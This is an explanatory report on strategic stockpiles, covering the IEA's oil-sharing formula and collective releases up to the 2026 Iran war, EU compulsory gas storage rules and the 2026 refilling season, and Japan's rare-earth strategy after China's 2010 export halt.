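In an emergency, a government that owns oil can put it up for sale, while one that relies on an industry obligation lowers the minimum that companies must hold. This allows companies to sell but does not necessarily make them do so, and a refiner that expects prices to keep rising may wait. Industry stocks have the advantage of already being in the ordinary supply chain, often as diesel or petrol that a filling station can sell within days.

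### The 7% trigger and the sharing formula

The founders of the IEA feared another embargo aimed at particular countries, so they supplemented national stocks with a formula for dividing whatever oil the group could still get.

The formula applied when the group lost, or could expect to lose, at least 7% of its normal consumption. Every member would then cut its own consumption by 7%. (If the loss reached 12%, the cut would rise to 10%.) Members would cover the remaining shortfall from their stocks, in proportion to the stocks the treaty required of them. Each member's right to supply was therefore

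supply right = permitted consumption − its share of the stock drawdown.

A member that was getting more than its right had to pass the surplus to members getting less.

In a group of two countries, Country A consumes 6 million barrels a day and imports 4 million of them, while Country B consumes 4 million and imports all of them. An embargo on B alone removes 1 million barrels a day, or 10% of the group's consumption. After the 7% cut, A may consume 5.58 million and B 3.72 million, a total of 9.3 million. Only 9 million is available, so the two must draw 300,000 a day from stocks. Each supplies 150,000 because their net imports are equal. Subtracting this from permitted consumption gives A a supply right of 5.43 million and B one of 3.57 million. Since B is receiving only 3 million, A must send it 570,000 barrels a day, even though A is not under embargo.

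A member that alone lost more than 7% of its consumption could also claim help, but had to bear the first 7% itself. Once the agency's staff found that the group had reached the threshold, the measures took effect unless a large majority on the governing board voted to stop them. An applicant to the American uranium reserve, by contrast, receives nothing until several officials agree.

The treaty also needed support in national law, because a member with a surplus might have export controls. An American statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Part B*, exempts oil shipments under the sharing scheme from certain export restrictions. But the government can use that power only after the IEA has activated the allocation.

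None of the six collective actions used the formula. The Iranian revolution of 1979 had exposed its main weakness. The group's supply loss stayed below 7%, yet panic buying helped more than double the oil price. In 1984 the members agreed on a method that let them release stocks early, in whatever amount they judged useful, without a fixed threshold.

Under the formula, a member cut off by its suppliers had a claim to a definite number of barrels, but in a collective release the oil goes to whoever pays for it, and no member can demand a delivery. The release does lower the price everywhere, and a single world market also weakens an embargo on one country. The American exemption from export restrictions does not apply to a collective release, because the members have not activated the allocation. When leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met about the diesel shortage in October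 2026, they had to reaffirm separately that they would not restrict energy exports to one another.

### The temptation to hold too little

A release from one country's stock helps every country that buys oil, so each government has a reason to let others pay for storage.

Suppose five countries each import 2 million barrels a day, and a crisis lasts 100 days. Each can keep a stock of 50 million barrels, at a net cost of $1 billion after it sells the oil. Releasing one stock adds 500,000 barrels a day to world supply and lowers the price by $2 a barrel. Each importer then saves 2 million × 100 × $2, or $400 million.

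| Who holds a stock | Fall in price | One country's saving | Its cost | Its net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only this country | $2 | $0.4 billion | $1 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| All five | $10 | $2 billion | $1 billion | +$1 billion |
| The other four | $8 | $1.6 billion | $0 | +$1.6 billion |

All five are better off if they all hold stocks than if none do. But each does better still by dropping out, whatever the others do. Economists call this free riding, and without an agreement it may result in no stocks at all.

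The 90-day rule requires each member to bear the cost of holding stocks, on the understanding that the others do too. Both the required stocks and the benefit of a lower price rise with a member's net imports, so the burden is shared roughly fairly. Members report their stocks to the agency every month, so a government cannot easily hide a shortfall. However, the treaty has no fines and relies mostly on pressure from other members. Importers outside the IEA benefit from the same fall in price without paying for the stocks.

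Members are again tempted to free-ride during a crisis, because a country that sells late benefits from the others' sales and still has its oil, which may be worth more by then. A joint decision with a published pledge for each country makes such delay easier to see.

Public stocks may also displace private ones, a problem the rule does less to address. For example, suppose a trader can buy oil at $80 a barrel and store it for a year at a cost of $10. The trader sees a 10% chance that a crisis will push the price to $200 and otherwise expects to sell at $80. The expected gain is 0.1 × $120, or $12, which exceeds the storage cost. If the trader thinks a government release would hold the crisis price to $160, the expected gain falls to $8 and the trader doesn't store the oil. A public stock of 50 million barrels that displaces 20 million barrels of private oil adds only 30 million to the country's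 protection.

Nobody can measure this displacement directly, because it consists of oil that firms decided not to buy. Governments can limit it by releasing stocks only in serious disruptions, so that traders can still profit from storing oil for smaller ones. Requiring companies to hold stocks does not remove the problem, because a company may count oil it would have kept anyway toward the requirement.

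### Six collective actions

| Date | Cause | Amount agreed |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, partly through lower demand |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
| April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 120 million barrels |
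| March 2026 | Iran war | 400 million barrels |

The disruptions had little in common. Hurricane Katrina damaged American oil production and refineries in 2005, so the other members helped the United States, the group's largest holder of oil. Members can release oil in response to a storm or a war without deciding who was to blame, whereas the IAEA might have to decide that before releasing uranium.

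### The price effect in 2022

Xu (2026), in *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply*, reports that the two releases of 2022 came to 182.7 million barrels, then a record. The volume on offer was larger, because the United States supplied its half of the second release from a separate programme, announced on 31 March, to sell 180 million barrels over six months. With 60 million from the other members, about 240 million barrels were on offer from that spring.

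The US Treasury estimated in July 2022 that these sales had lowered the price of American petrol by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. Its main method combined the volume of oil with published estimates of how strongly supply and demand respond to price. The range is wide because small differences in those estimates change the result a lot, as a simplified calculation shows. Selling 240 million barrels over 180 days adds 1.3 million barrels a day, or about 1.3% of world consumption. If a 1% fall in price shifts the balance of supply and demand by 0.2%, the price must fall by about 7% for the market to absorb the extra oil. If the shift is only 0.1%, the price must fall by 13%. With crude at $100 a barrel and 42 gallons to the barrel, these falls equal 16 and 32 cents a gallon.

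Such calculations assume that the released oil adds to supply. The effect is smaller if refiners store some of it or if oil exporters produce less in response. The calculations also leave out the rise in price when governments later buy the oil back.

Another method is to measure the price change on the day a release is announced, which avoids assumptions about how buyers and sellers respond, but it gave contradictory results in 2022. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose by about 7% on 1 March, when the members agreed on the first release. American crude fell by about 7% on 31 March, when President Biden announced the 180 million barrels. The first release surely did not raise prices; traders were also reacting to the war that day, and some may have expected a bigger release. A single day's price change is therefore weak evidence of a release's effect, and the Treasury's range is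 probably the better guide, provided one treats it as the effect of oil that did reach consumers.

### Four hundred million barrels in 2026

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026 and quickly choked off tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to ENGINE's *IEA launches ‘largest ever’ oil stock release amid Middle East conflict* (2026). On 11 March, all 32 IEA members agreed to make 400 million barrels available. They then held more than 1.2 billion barrels in public stocks and another 600 million in stocks that governments required industry to hold, according to Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026).

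Pledges soon reached 426 million barrels. The IEA (2026) published the split:

| Country | Million barrels | Share | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | 40% | Government crude |
| Japan | 79.8 | 19% | 54.0 government crude, 25.8 industry products |
| Canada | 23.6 | 6% | Extra production |
| South Korea | 22.5 | 5% | Not specified at first |
| Germany | 19.5 | 5% | Public stocks |
| France | 14.6 | 3% | Not specified at first |
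| United Kingdom | 14.0 | 3% | Industry stocks |
| 23 other members | 79.8 | 19% | Mostly industry stocks, where specified |

About 28 million of these barrels were new production from Canada and Mexico rather than stored oil. According to an earlier IEA update (2026), Asian and Pacific members could start releasing oil immediately, while oil from Europe and the Americas would follow from the end of March.

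Around 20 million barrels a day had passed through the strait in 2025. Against the loss of that whole flow, the release would last

400 million ÷ 20 million a day = 20 days.

The actual loss was smaller, partly because Saudi Arabia could pipe crude across the country to the Red Sea. From March to September, world supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). At that rate, 400 million barrels would cover the shortfall for 50 days.

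Both figures would hold only if members could deliver the oil as fast as the market lost it, which they could not. Analysts quoted in IENE's *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* thought the daily pace would matter at least as much as the total. Their example was a release of 100 million barrels in the first month, or 3.3 million a day. Members actually released about 330 million barrels in the 218 days to 15 October, an average of 1.5 million a day, which replaced less than a fifth of the lost supply.

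The United States had planned to deliver its share in about 120 days. It awarded the last contracts on 29 October, more than seven months after the decision.

### How the market closed the gap

Lower consumption made up for more of the lost supply than the emergency stocks did. World demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third. Over those six months, the drop totaled about 800 million barrels, roughly two and a half times the emergency release. Some of it came from efficiency or a switch to electric vehicles, but much of it came from people and firms going without oil because it was too expensive or unavailable.

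World inventories supplied another part, falling to 509 million barrels below their pre-war level by the end of September (Schuler, 2026, *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*). The emergency release could account for up to two-thirds of that decline.

The release probably restrained prices. The method used for 2022, applied to 1.5 million barrels a day, suggests that crude was about 7–15% cheaper than it would otherwise have been, though this estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions about how buyers respond. The release did not stop a severe shortage of diesel. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reported that diesel prices were at record highs in many markets in October, seven months into the release.

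Diesel remained a problem partly because the stocks did not match the shortage. The entire American contribution was crude, which is of little use where refineries have no room to process it. The wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries as well as blocking ships, and Middle Eastern exports of refined products fell from 4.7 million barrels a day before the war to 1.9 million in September. European members' contributions suited the shortage better, since about two-thirds of their early pledges were refined products. The IAEA's uranium bank has a similar gap, because its uranium must still be fabricated into fuel before a reactor can use it.

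On 2 October the G7 leaders called for releasing 100 million barrels over four months, with much of the diesel in the first 20 days. JPMorgan's analysts saw this as faster delivery of barrels already promised, not a new intervention (Occhino, *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*, 2026). The IEA's board then agreed to bring forward more than 20 million barrels of diesel, and some members planned to exceed their pledges, which would take the total past 400 million barrels (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026). Disruptions in the Middle East and Russia had cut world exports of diesel and similar fuel by about 1.3 million barrels a day in September, so 20 million barrels would cover that loss for about 15 days.

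By then the crude market was recovering because more tankers were getting through. Flows through Hormuz reached 11.8 million barrels a day in October, still far below the previous 20 million, according to Waters in *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*. World supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, and inventories rose by 52 million barrels that month. The IEA expected a surplus for the fourth quarter as a whole, although diesel remained scarce.

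The IEA had described the purpose of the stocks this way in March, when it called the release a welcome buffer but considered it more important to restore regular shipping through the strait, which would require insurance and physical protection for ships. The buffer gave governments and companies some months to arrange the insurance and protection and to reroute cargoes.

The collective release could not have replaced Gulf oil for long, even at full strength. A shortfall of 8 million barrels a day from March to September adds up to about 1.7 billion barrels, and the members' entire emergency stock, public and industrial, was about 1.8 billion. Had members been able to release enough to cover the whole shortfall, they would have reached October with almost nothing left and the strait still half closed. When a supply loss is permanent, a stock only gives a country limited time to find new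 suppliers or learn to use less.

### Refilling the caverns

IEA governments still held around 1.1 billion barrels in October, including more than 200 million of diesel (Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026)). The American reserve was more depleted. It had entered the crisis with about 415 million barrels, already below its peak after the 2022 sales and others ordered by Congress. By 16 October it held 282.7 million, 39.6% of capacity, and the remaining deliveries would reduce it to about 243 million. In early December it was still near its lowest level since 1982 (Egan's *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982* (2026)).

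Energy Secretary Chris Wright warned that draining the reserve too far could damage the salt caverns, so some of the remaining oil may not be usable. GAO found that the reserve was ageing and had no target size. Without a target, nobody can say whether 243 million barrels is too little, or when a refill would be complete.

The refill is already under contract. The government lent the oil to companies instead of selling it. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026), they borrowed 172 million barrels and must return more than 216 million, starting in early 2027. The department values the premium of 44 million barrels, about 26%, at more than $4 billion, or roughly $91 a barrel. If every borrower delivers, the reserve will reach about 459 million barrels, more than before the war but less than two-thirds full.

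Such a loan commits the borrowers to refilling the stock, unlike a sale from the American uranium reserve, but it leaves the country exposed until they do. If a second crisis came in early 2027, the caverns would be at their emptiest, and the government would have to choose between demanding the oil back in a tight market and letting the borrowers return it later.

Other countries will be buying oil at the same time. Offshore Engineer's *Iran War Sparks Global Rush to Build Strategic Oil Reserves* (2026) reports that by June, vulnerable countries hit hard by the war were trying to build their own oil and gas storage, which could create demand for 500 million barrels. Spread over two years, that is almost 700,000 barrels a day, in addition to what IEA members need to refill their stocks. Zawya's *Strategic oil reserve buying set to support crude demand through 2028* forecasts that such purchases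 will continue to support crude demand for more than two years.

The rush to build national storage casts doubt on the hope that a shared reserve will persuade countries not to build their own. The IEA's release lowered the price for non-members too, but they had no say in its timing or in what kind of fuel it contained, and a somewhat lower price does little for a country whose cargoes haven't arrived. National storage is at least cheaper to duplicate than an enrichment plant or a frontier AI company. Unlike those, it also helps other countries, because any oil released from it in the next crisis will lower the price for everyone else.

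## Compulsory gas storage in Europe

EU members have had to store natural gas as well as oil since 2022, when Russia cut most of its pipeline deliveries. A set share of storage space must be full by a set date, whether the state or private companies own the sites and the gas. This secures a stock for the start of winter. After the filling date, the owners can mostly sell the gas when they like, without the formal decision needed to release emergency oil stocks.

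### When the supplier owns the store

Gas companies normally buy gas in summer, when demand is low, store it underground and sell it in winter. They do this if they expect the winter price to exceed the summer price by more than the cost of storage. This works fairly well for cold weather but less well for a political cutoff, because much of the damage from a severe shortage falls on households and factories, and a trader who expects the government to cap prices in a crisis will not earn enough from storing gas to prevent a shortage.

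The owner of a storage site may also supply the gas. In 2021 Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, controlled several sites in the EU, including Rehden, the largest in Germany. These sites were far emptier at the start of winter than those run by other companies.

A gas supplier can profit by leaving its storage empty. If filling 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) would earn €5 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a company gives up €50 million by not doing so. But if the resulting scarcity adds €1 per MWh to the price of another 100 TWh that the company sells, it gains €100 million. Gazprom also had an innocent explanation, since it was refilling Russia's own stores after a cold winter. Its customers could not tell which motive mattered more, and the sites were empty either way. A country that imports AI has a similar weakness if companies from the supplier country own the data centres on its soil.

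### Who had to fill and who had to share

*Regulation (EU) 2022/1032* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) required each state with underground storage to fill it to 80% of capacity by 1 November 2022, and to 90% by the same date in later years. From 2023 each state also had intermediate targets for February, May, July and September. A state that fell more than five percentage points behind had to act at once. If it stayed well behind, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could recommend measures and, a month later, order them.

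Governments could choose how to comply. They could make suppliers store gas in proportion to their sales to households and other protected customers, or compensate companies that lost money by storing it. They could take back storage space that a company had booked but left empty, and still charge the company for it. As a last resort, they could appoint a body to buy the gas.

The regulation capped each state's storage duty at 35% of its average yearly consumption, because a target based only on capacity would have been unfair to a small country with large storage sites. For example, a country that uses 90 TWh a year and has 100 TWh of space would have had to store a full year's supply without the cap, but only 31.5 TWh with it. States without storage had to arrange for 15% of their yearly consumption to be in other members' sites by 1 November, or agree on another way to share the cost.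 Like the 90-day oil rule, this made it harder for one country to rely on stocks that its neighbours had paid for.

Gas stored abroad is useful only if the host country lets it leave. The regulation forbids governments from restricting cross-border use of storage when they carry out the filling rule. A 2017 regulation adds a duty of solidarity in severe emergencies. If a state can no longer supply its households and essential services such as hospitals, a directly connected neighbour must send it gas in return for compensation, even if that means cutting off some of its own factories. An IEA member has no such claim on its partners in a collective oil release. But no state invoked the duty during the 2022 gas crisis, so nobody knows whether a government would cut off its own factories to supply a neighbour's households.

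The 2022 regulation also addressed the ownership problem. National authorities must certify every storage operator, and must refuse if whoever controls it could endanger supply. They can then make that owner sell its stake. Larger sites that had been unusually empty in March 2021 and March 2022, with 30% full as the threshold, were to be reviewed first. The EU average for the end of March had been 35% over six years. The regulation does not name Gazprom, though its sites were the obvious concern. Germany had already taken control of Gazprom's German subsidiary in April 2022, and it is now a state-owned company called SEFE.

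### The buying rush of 2022

The EU easily beat its first gas storage target. Its sites were about 95% full on 1 November 2022, and Germany's were close to full on 1 November every year from 2022 to 2024, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany widely misses winter gas storage target, fuelling calls for mandatory filling* (2026).

Filling gas storage in 2022 was expensive. The benchmark Dutch gas price rose from around €20 per MWh in early 2021 to above €300 in late August 2022. Trading Hub Europe, the company that manages Germany's gas market, spent close to €9 billion on gas for storage that year. It later sold gas at a loss, which German gas users covered through a levy.

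Storage purchases were only one cause of the price peak. Russia had cut flows through its largest pipeline to Germany to a fifth of capacity. Drought and repairs had also reduced hydroelectric and nuclear output, so power stations needed more gas. By the end of October the price had fallen by more than half, partly because storage was full and the compulsory buyers had left the market, and partly because the autumn was unusually mild.

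In 2022, Russian pipeline deliveries to the EU fell by roughly 80 billion cubic metres. Imports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship, rose by about 50 billion, and consumption fell by about 55 billion. This more than covered the loss, leaving a surplus of some 25 billion cubic metres. Most of the surplus went into storage, which ended the year much fuller than it began. Lower demand and LNG therefore replaced the Russian gas, while storage moved some of the supply from summer to winter. Mild weather explains part of the fall in demand, and high prices explain much of the rest, in part because factories that could not afford the gas cut production.

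Storage matters more within a single winter. Stored gas covered around 30% of EU gas consumption in winter 2024–25 and 26% the following winter, according to the *Winter Supply Outlook 2026/2027* (2026), a forecast by ENTSOG, the association of European gas network operators.

### The price of a public deadline

A fixed deadline can make compulsory storage needlessly expensive. In a hypothetical example, European companies must store 60 TWh of gas by 1 November. The price starts each month at €30 per MWh and rises by €2 for every TWh they buy that month.

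| How they buy | Purchases per month | Price per MWh | Total bill | Gas stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over six months | 10 TWh | €50 | €3.0 billion | 60 TWh |
| Everything in the last two months | 30 TWh | €90 | €5.4 billion | 60 TWh |
| In the last two months, but never above €70 | 20 TWh | €70 | €2.8 billion | 40 TWh |

Companies have a reason to delay filling storage if summer gas costs more than they expect to sell it for in winter. Buying early would lock in a loss, and by October the price may have dropped or the government may have offered a subsidy. If every company waits, they end up buying at the same time.

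The target and current storage levels are public, so sellers can work out how much gas Europe still has to buy. A trader with a cargo in August can hold out for a better offer in October because the buyers have to meet the target. Buyers with a price limit have more bargaining power, but in the example they enter winter a third short.

The rule can also weaken the private incentive to store gas. Compulsory buying raises the summer price and full storage lowers the winter price, which shrinks the price gap that normally pays for storage. Public oil stocks can displace private ones similarly.

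If governments all promised to install a certain number of AI chips by the same date, they would face a similar problem, because they would mostly be bidding against one another for chips made by one company, TSMC.

### Looser rules from 2025

By 2025 many European governments thought the deadline was raising prices. The Sun's *EU eases gas storage rules to prevent price spikes* reports their concern that the deadline revealed to traders how much gas Europeans had to buy. The European Parliament also blamed speculation around the target for higher summer costs, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Gas storage*. Neither report estimates the extra cost, but the mechanism is plausible.

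The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1733* (2025) extended the scheme to the end of 2027 and relaxed it. A state can now reach 90% on any day between 1 October and 1 December, and does not have to stay there. The intermediate targets are only indicative. In "difficult conditions", which include high prices and a small gap between summer and winter prices, a state may aim up to 10 points lower, but must justify this to the Commission. The Commission can allow another five points for one season. Some states, such as those that produce more gas than they use, can claim a further five. With these allowances, the minimum is 75% for most countries and 70% for a few.

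In April 2025, governments backed an earlier, looser version, which the Commission calculated would have lowered the effective goal to 67%, according to Energy Connects' *EU Nations Support More Leeway to Fill Gas Storage Before Winter*.

The amendment also replaced the Commission's specific power to order a lagging state to act with a power only to recommend action. A wider window should make purchases less predictable and so cheaper. The lower target is harder to defend. It lets an importer reduce its reserve when prices are high, but high prices are often a sign that gas is already scarce and that the coming winter may be difficult, which is when the importer is most likely to need the reserve.

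### The 2026 refilling season

The new rules faced a severe test in their first full season. EU gas storage sites were 28% full on 1 April 2026, a month after the Iran war began. The near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted a route that carried about a fifth of the world's LNG trade, and Iranian attacks had damaged Qatari gas plants, which Qatar expected would take years to repair.

The EU lost little gas directly. Qatar had supplied 7% of the EU's LNG the previous winter, or 4% of its total gas imports, according to *Middle East impact* (2026), a summary by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. But Asian customers who had lost Qatari gas now competed with Europeans for cargoes from the United States and elsewhere. When refilling began, gas for summer delivery cost more than gas for the following winter (S&P Global, *Europe enters gas summer cycle under fragile supply outlook*,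 2026), so anyone who stored gas at those prices could expect to lose money.

In April ENTSOG (2026) urged companies to start filling immediately and continue until November. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, invited states to lower their targets to 80% as early as possible. Officials hoped a long filling period would avoid an end-of-summer rush, according to EU Reporter's *Gas Coordination Group confirms EU preparedness for the upcoming summer season* (2026). ACER considered 80% achievable if LNG imports matched those of 2025, whereas 90% would require 13% more. It estimated that filling would cost an extra €10–15 billion if gas cost €50 per MWh, and the price had returned to that level by mid-July, Gas Outlook (2026) reported.

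| Date | EU storage level |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | 83% |
| 1 April 2026 | 28% |
| Early September 2026 | 65% |
| 1 October 2026 | 72% |
| 1 November 2026 | About 75% |
| 2 December 2026 | About 64% |

The September level was the lowest for the time of year in 15 years (Gaveas, 2026, *Στο 65% τα αποθέματα φυσικού αερίου της ΕΕ*). Germany then told SEFE to buy extra gas, and Jørgensen urged governments to reduce consumption. *Panic and capitulation won't save Europe* (Kennedy, 2026) dismisses these steps as late and ineffective. The criticism of the timing is fair because Germany added a buyer to the market just before winter, much as in the second row of the price example.

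On 1 November the EU's gas storage was 75% full, 15 percentage points below its target. The missing gas, about 170 TWh, would have cost some €8.5 billion at €50 per MWh. Companies and governments avoided that expense but took on more risk. Last winter the EU withdrew about 620 TWh from storage. If it withdraws as much this winter, storage will be roughly 17% full in April 2027, below the 30% target that ENTSOG uses in its forecast. In October the research institute IEEFA warned that the EU might have to use 7% less gas over the winter, according to Euronews' *EU may need to cut winter gas demand by 7%* (2026).

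A half-empty gas store also delivers more slowly than a full one, because the pressure inside falls as the gas leaves. Two German gas associations warn that this could cause difficulties from February. A country can therefore have enough gas for the average day but be unable to withdraw it fast enough in a late cold spell.

Europe has more ways to import gas than it did in 2022. Its LNG terminals can handle about 1,600 TWh over a winter, twice what was in storage on 1 October. But the terminals can only unload cargoes that European buyers have secured, and those buyers might have to outbid Asian buyers during a cold spell that hits both regions.

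### Firm targets or flexible ones

On 2 December 2026 the Commission proposed to let the 90% target lapse at the end of 2027 and rely more on national risk assessments, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Energiesicherheit*. Jørgensen denied that the EU was abandoning storage and said the change would end a uniform solution imposed from above. The Parliament and member governments still have to consider the plan.

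Germany shows why a uniform target has lost support and why neighbouring countries might still want one. Its storage sites were about 61.5% full on 1 November, against a national target of around 70%, and 51% full a month later. The economy ministry insists that the winter's supply is safe. Klaus Müller, who heads the grid regulator, no longer considers storage targets essential, though he warned that low levels could raise prices. INES, the storage industry's association, wants binding rules. Its members would profit from them, but INES is right that current incentives did not fill the sites. German storage also serves a connected European market, so a shortage would harm people who had no say in German policy.

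The experience of 2022 supports requiring a firm quantity of gas in storage. Governments filled the stores when private buyers might not have, though at a very high price. The complaints about cost are mostly about the deadline for filling the stores. The EU could keep a firm minimum and let states buy the gas over a longer period, including in years when it is cheap. The 2025 amendment instead relaxed both the quantity and the deadline.

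Germany is considering something closer to that approach. A draft leaked in October would abolish its national filling targets by the end of March 2027 and create a strategic gas reserve. Under EU law, gas in strategic storage can be withdrawn only after notice to a public authority or with its permission, so a trader cannot sell it in December just because the price is high. A government could also fill such a reserve over several years, regardless of the gap between summer and winter prices. But the reserve could displace some private storage. Neighbours that have relied on German storage would also need a clear right to draw on the reserve, because a national risk assessment may leave out their needs.

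## Mineral stockpiles against a dominant supplier

Europe got through the loss of Russian gas largely because other countries had gas to sell. Buyers of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, have far fewer alternatives, because China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. A country stockpiling them has to buy much of its stock from China, the supplier it is guarding against.

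### Why refining is the bottleneck

Most of the 17 rare earths are not especially rare. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) puts China's share of known reserves at about 30%. Light rare earths, such as neodymium, are fairly plentiful, while heavy ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, are scarcer. Manufacturers add the heavy ones to magnets that must keep their strength in a hot motor.

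Rare earths occur mixed together in ore, and they are so chemically similar that separating them takes a long series of steps. The process leaves acidic waste and thousands of tonnes of low-level radioactive residue, according to *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China* (Davis, 2025). The United States led production in the 1980s, but lower costs, looser environmental rules and state investment had moved the industry to China by the early 2000s. Opening a mine elsewhere does little to reduce a buyer's dependence on China if the ore still has to be refined there.

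### The halt of 2010

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later, Japanese companies began to report that rare-earth shipments were not leaving Chinese ports. Japan released the captain on 25 September and some shipments resumed within days, but delays continued into November, according to Wang, Cook and Teixeira in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*.

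China never declared an embargo. Premier Wen Jiabao denied on 8 October that China had obstructed the trade, and the commerce minister had suggested that companies might be holding back shipments out of patriotism.

Some scholars doubt that there was an embargo. China had already cut its export quota for 2010 by about 40%, to just over 30,000 tonnes. Ifri, a French research institute, noted at the time that exporters were quickly using up the quota, so a fall in sales to Japan might have been unrelated to the boat incident. Vekasi cites a later analysis that found no significant change in imports at Japanese ports.

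The evidence for a halt is stronger. Japan's trade ministry surveyed firms that autumn, and all 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported trouble importing them. Traders had not expected the quota to run out before late October, and even Chinese producers with unused quota had stopped exporting. Monthly trade totals could easily miss a disruption of a few weeks, especially because they combine cheap and expensive metals. Smuggling may have made the figures even less reliable. In 2012 the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, more or less conceded that China had halted shipments.

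A reserve that opens only after a political disruption, as Russia's uranium reserve at Angarsk does, is hard to use when the supplier hasn't declared a cutoff. The captain was free four days after the reported halt began, and scholars still disagreed years later about whether it had happened.

### Stocks, a second supplier and thriftier magnets

Japan's trade ministry drew up a package worth just over $1 billion to reduce the country's dependence. Tatsuya Terazawa, the official in charge, told Davis that he knew nothing about rare earths when the crisis began.

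Japan already had public stocks of other metals. The ministry lists 34 "rare metals", including the rare earths, and its target was to stock 60 days of normal consumption, or 30 days for some metals, according to METI's *Japan's new international resource strategy to secure rare metals*. Argus, a commodity news service, reported that the government held only seven, including nickel, cobalt and tungsten. None was a rare earth. In 2020 the government allowed targets of up to 180 days for minerals with high geopolitical risk, according to the IEA's *International Resource Strategy*. The government generally keeps the stockpile's contents secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much dysprosium or yttrium, if any, it has bought since.

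Japan also paid for a second supplier. In 2011 Jogmec, the state agency for mineral security, and the trading company Sojitz provided $250 million in loans and equity to Lynas, an Australian miner that was short of money for a refinery in Malaysia. Local opposition and lawsuits over waste delayed the refinery by months, but Japan received its first large shipments in 2012. The refinery was the only large separation plant outside China until 2025.

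Japan committed a further A$200 million to Lynas in 2023, bringing its total commitment to about US$400 million, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Japan Ponies Up Another AUDS$200 Million to Secure Rare Earths from Lynas*. In return, Japan gained priority over up to 7,200 tonnes a year of neodymium-praseodymium, the main ingredient of strong magnets. This priority lasts until 2038 and applies whenever Lynas produces less than 9,600 tonnes.

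Most of the projects the ministry subsidised in 2010 aimed to reduce demand. Of the 160 projects, 65 sought to use less of the metals or replace them, 62 concerned recycling, and only seven aimed to diversify supply. Magnet makers, for example, learned to use less dysprosium by concentrating it at the surface of a magnet instead of mixing it throughout.

The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's quotas at the World Trade Organization in 2012. The organisation rejected China's environmental defence in 2014, and China then dropped the quotas. Beattie (2015), in *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly*, credits the market at least as much as the ruling, partly because Chinese exporters had been evading the government's limits. The case took more than two years and dealt with the published quotas, so it offered no remedy for an unannounced halt at the ports.

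### What reduced Japan's dependence

China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 85% in 2009 to 58% in 2020, according to Solís and Tagami in *What lessons can be learned from Japan’s critical minerals strategy?*. Tagami, a researcher at Tokyo's Institute of Geoeconomics, credits products that use less rare earth and new sources of supply. The share has since risen somewhat, and Davis put it at 60–70% in late 2025. TrendForce, a market research company, reports that China's share of rare-earth metal imports, excluding compounds, rose from about 50% in 2018 to 63% in 2024. Its share of heavy rare earths was still 100%.

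Nobody has measured how much each policy contributed, but the timing and the trade figures favour Tagami's explanation. The public stocks contained no rare earths, and the trade ruling came after much of the change. The import share also understates the benefit of using less. A country that halves its use of dysprosium but still buys all of it from China remains 100% dependent, but would have half as much to replace in a crisis.

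Vekasi tested what set off the search for new suppliers, using monthly trade data from 2005 to 2014 and an index of diversification:

index = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of each supplier country.

A country that buys 90% from one supplier and 10% from another scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. If it buys 60% from one and 20% from each of two others, it scores 0.56. Vekasi also adjusts for the number of suppliers. Japan's score rose from around 0.2 before the crisis to about 0.6. After allowing for prices and quotas, Vekasi found a jump of 0.14 in Japan following the halt and almost none in the United States, which suggests that fear of coercion drove the change. However, the method compares all months before September 2010 with all months after, so the jump also includes the effect of Japan's subsidies.

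Two other studies find that the 2010 restrictions did limited harm to their targets. *Market structure and economic sanctions* describes how buyers and sellers adjusted to keep Japan's costs down. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains* finds that restricting rare earths led manufacturers abroad to develop new technology, which may have left them better off.

### China's controls since 2025

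In April 2025 China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. In October it added five more, along with some processing technology, and extended its controls to foreign products containing Chinese material. After trade talks with Washington, it suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The April licensing requirement remains in force.

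China has also paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The pause now runs until 27 January 2027 and does not cover sales to military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). Successive two-month pauses leave American manufacturers little time to plan and give China a regular chance to ask for something in return.

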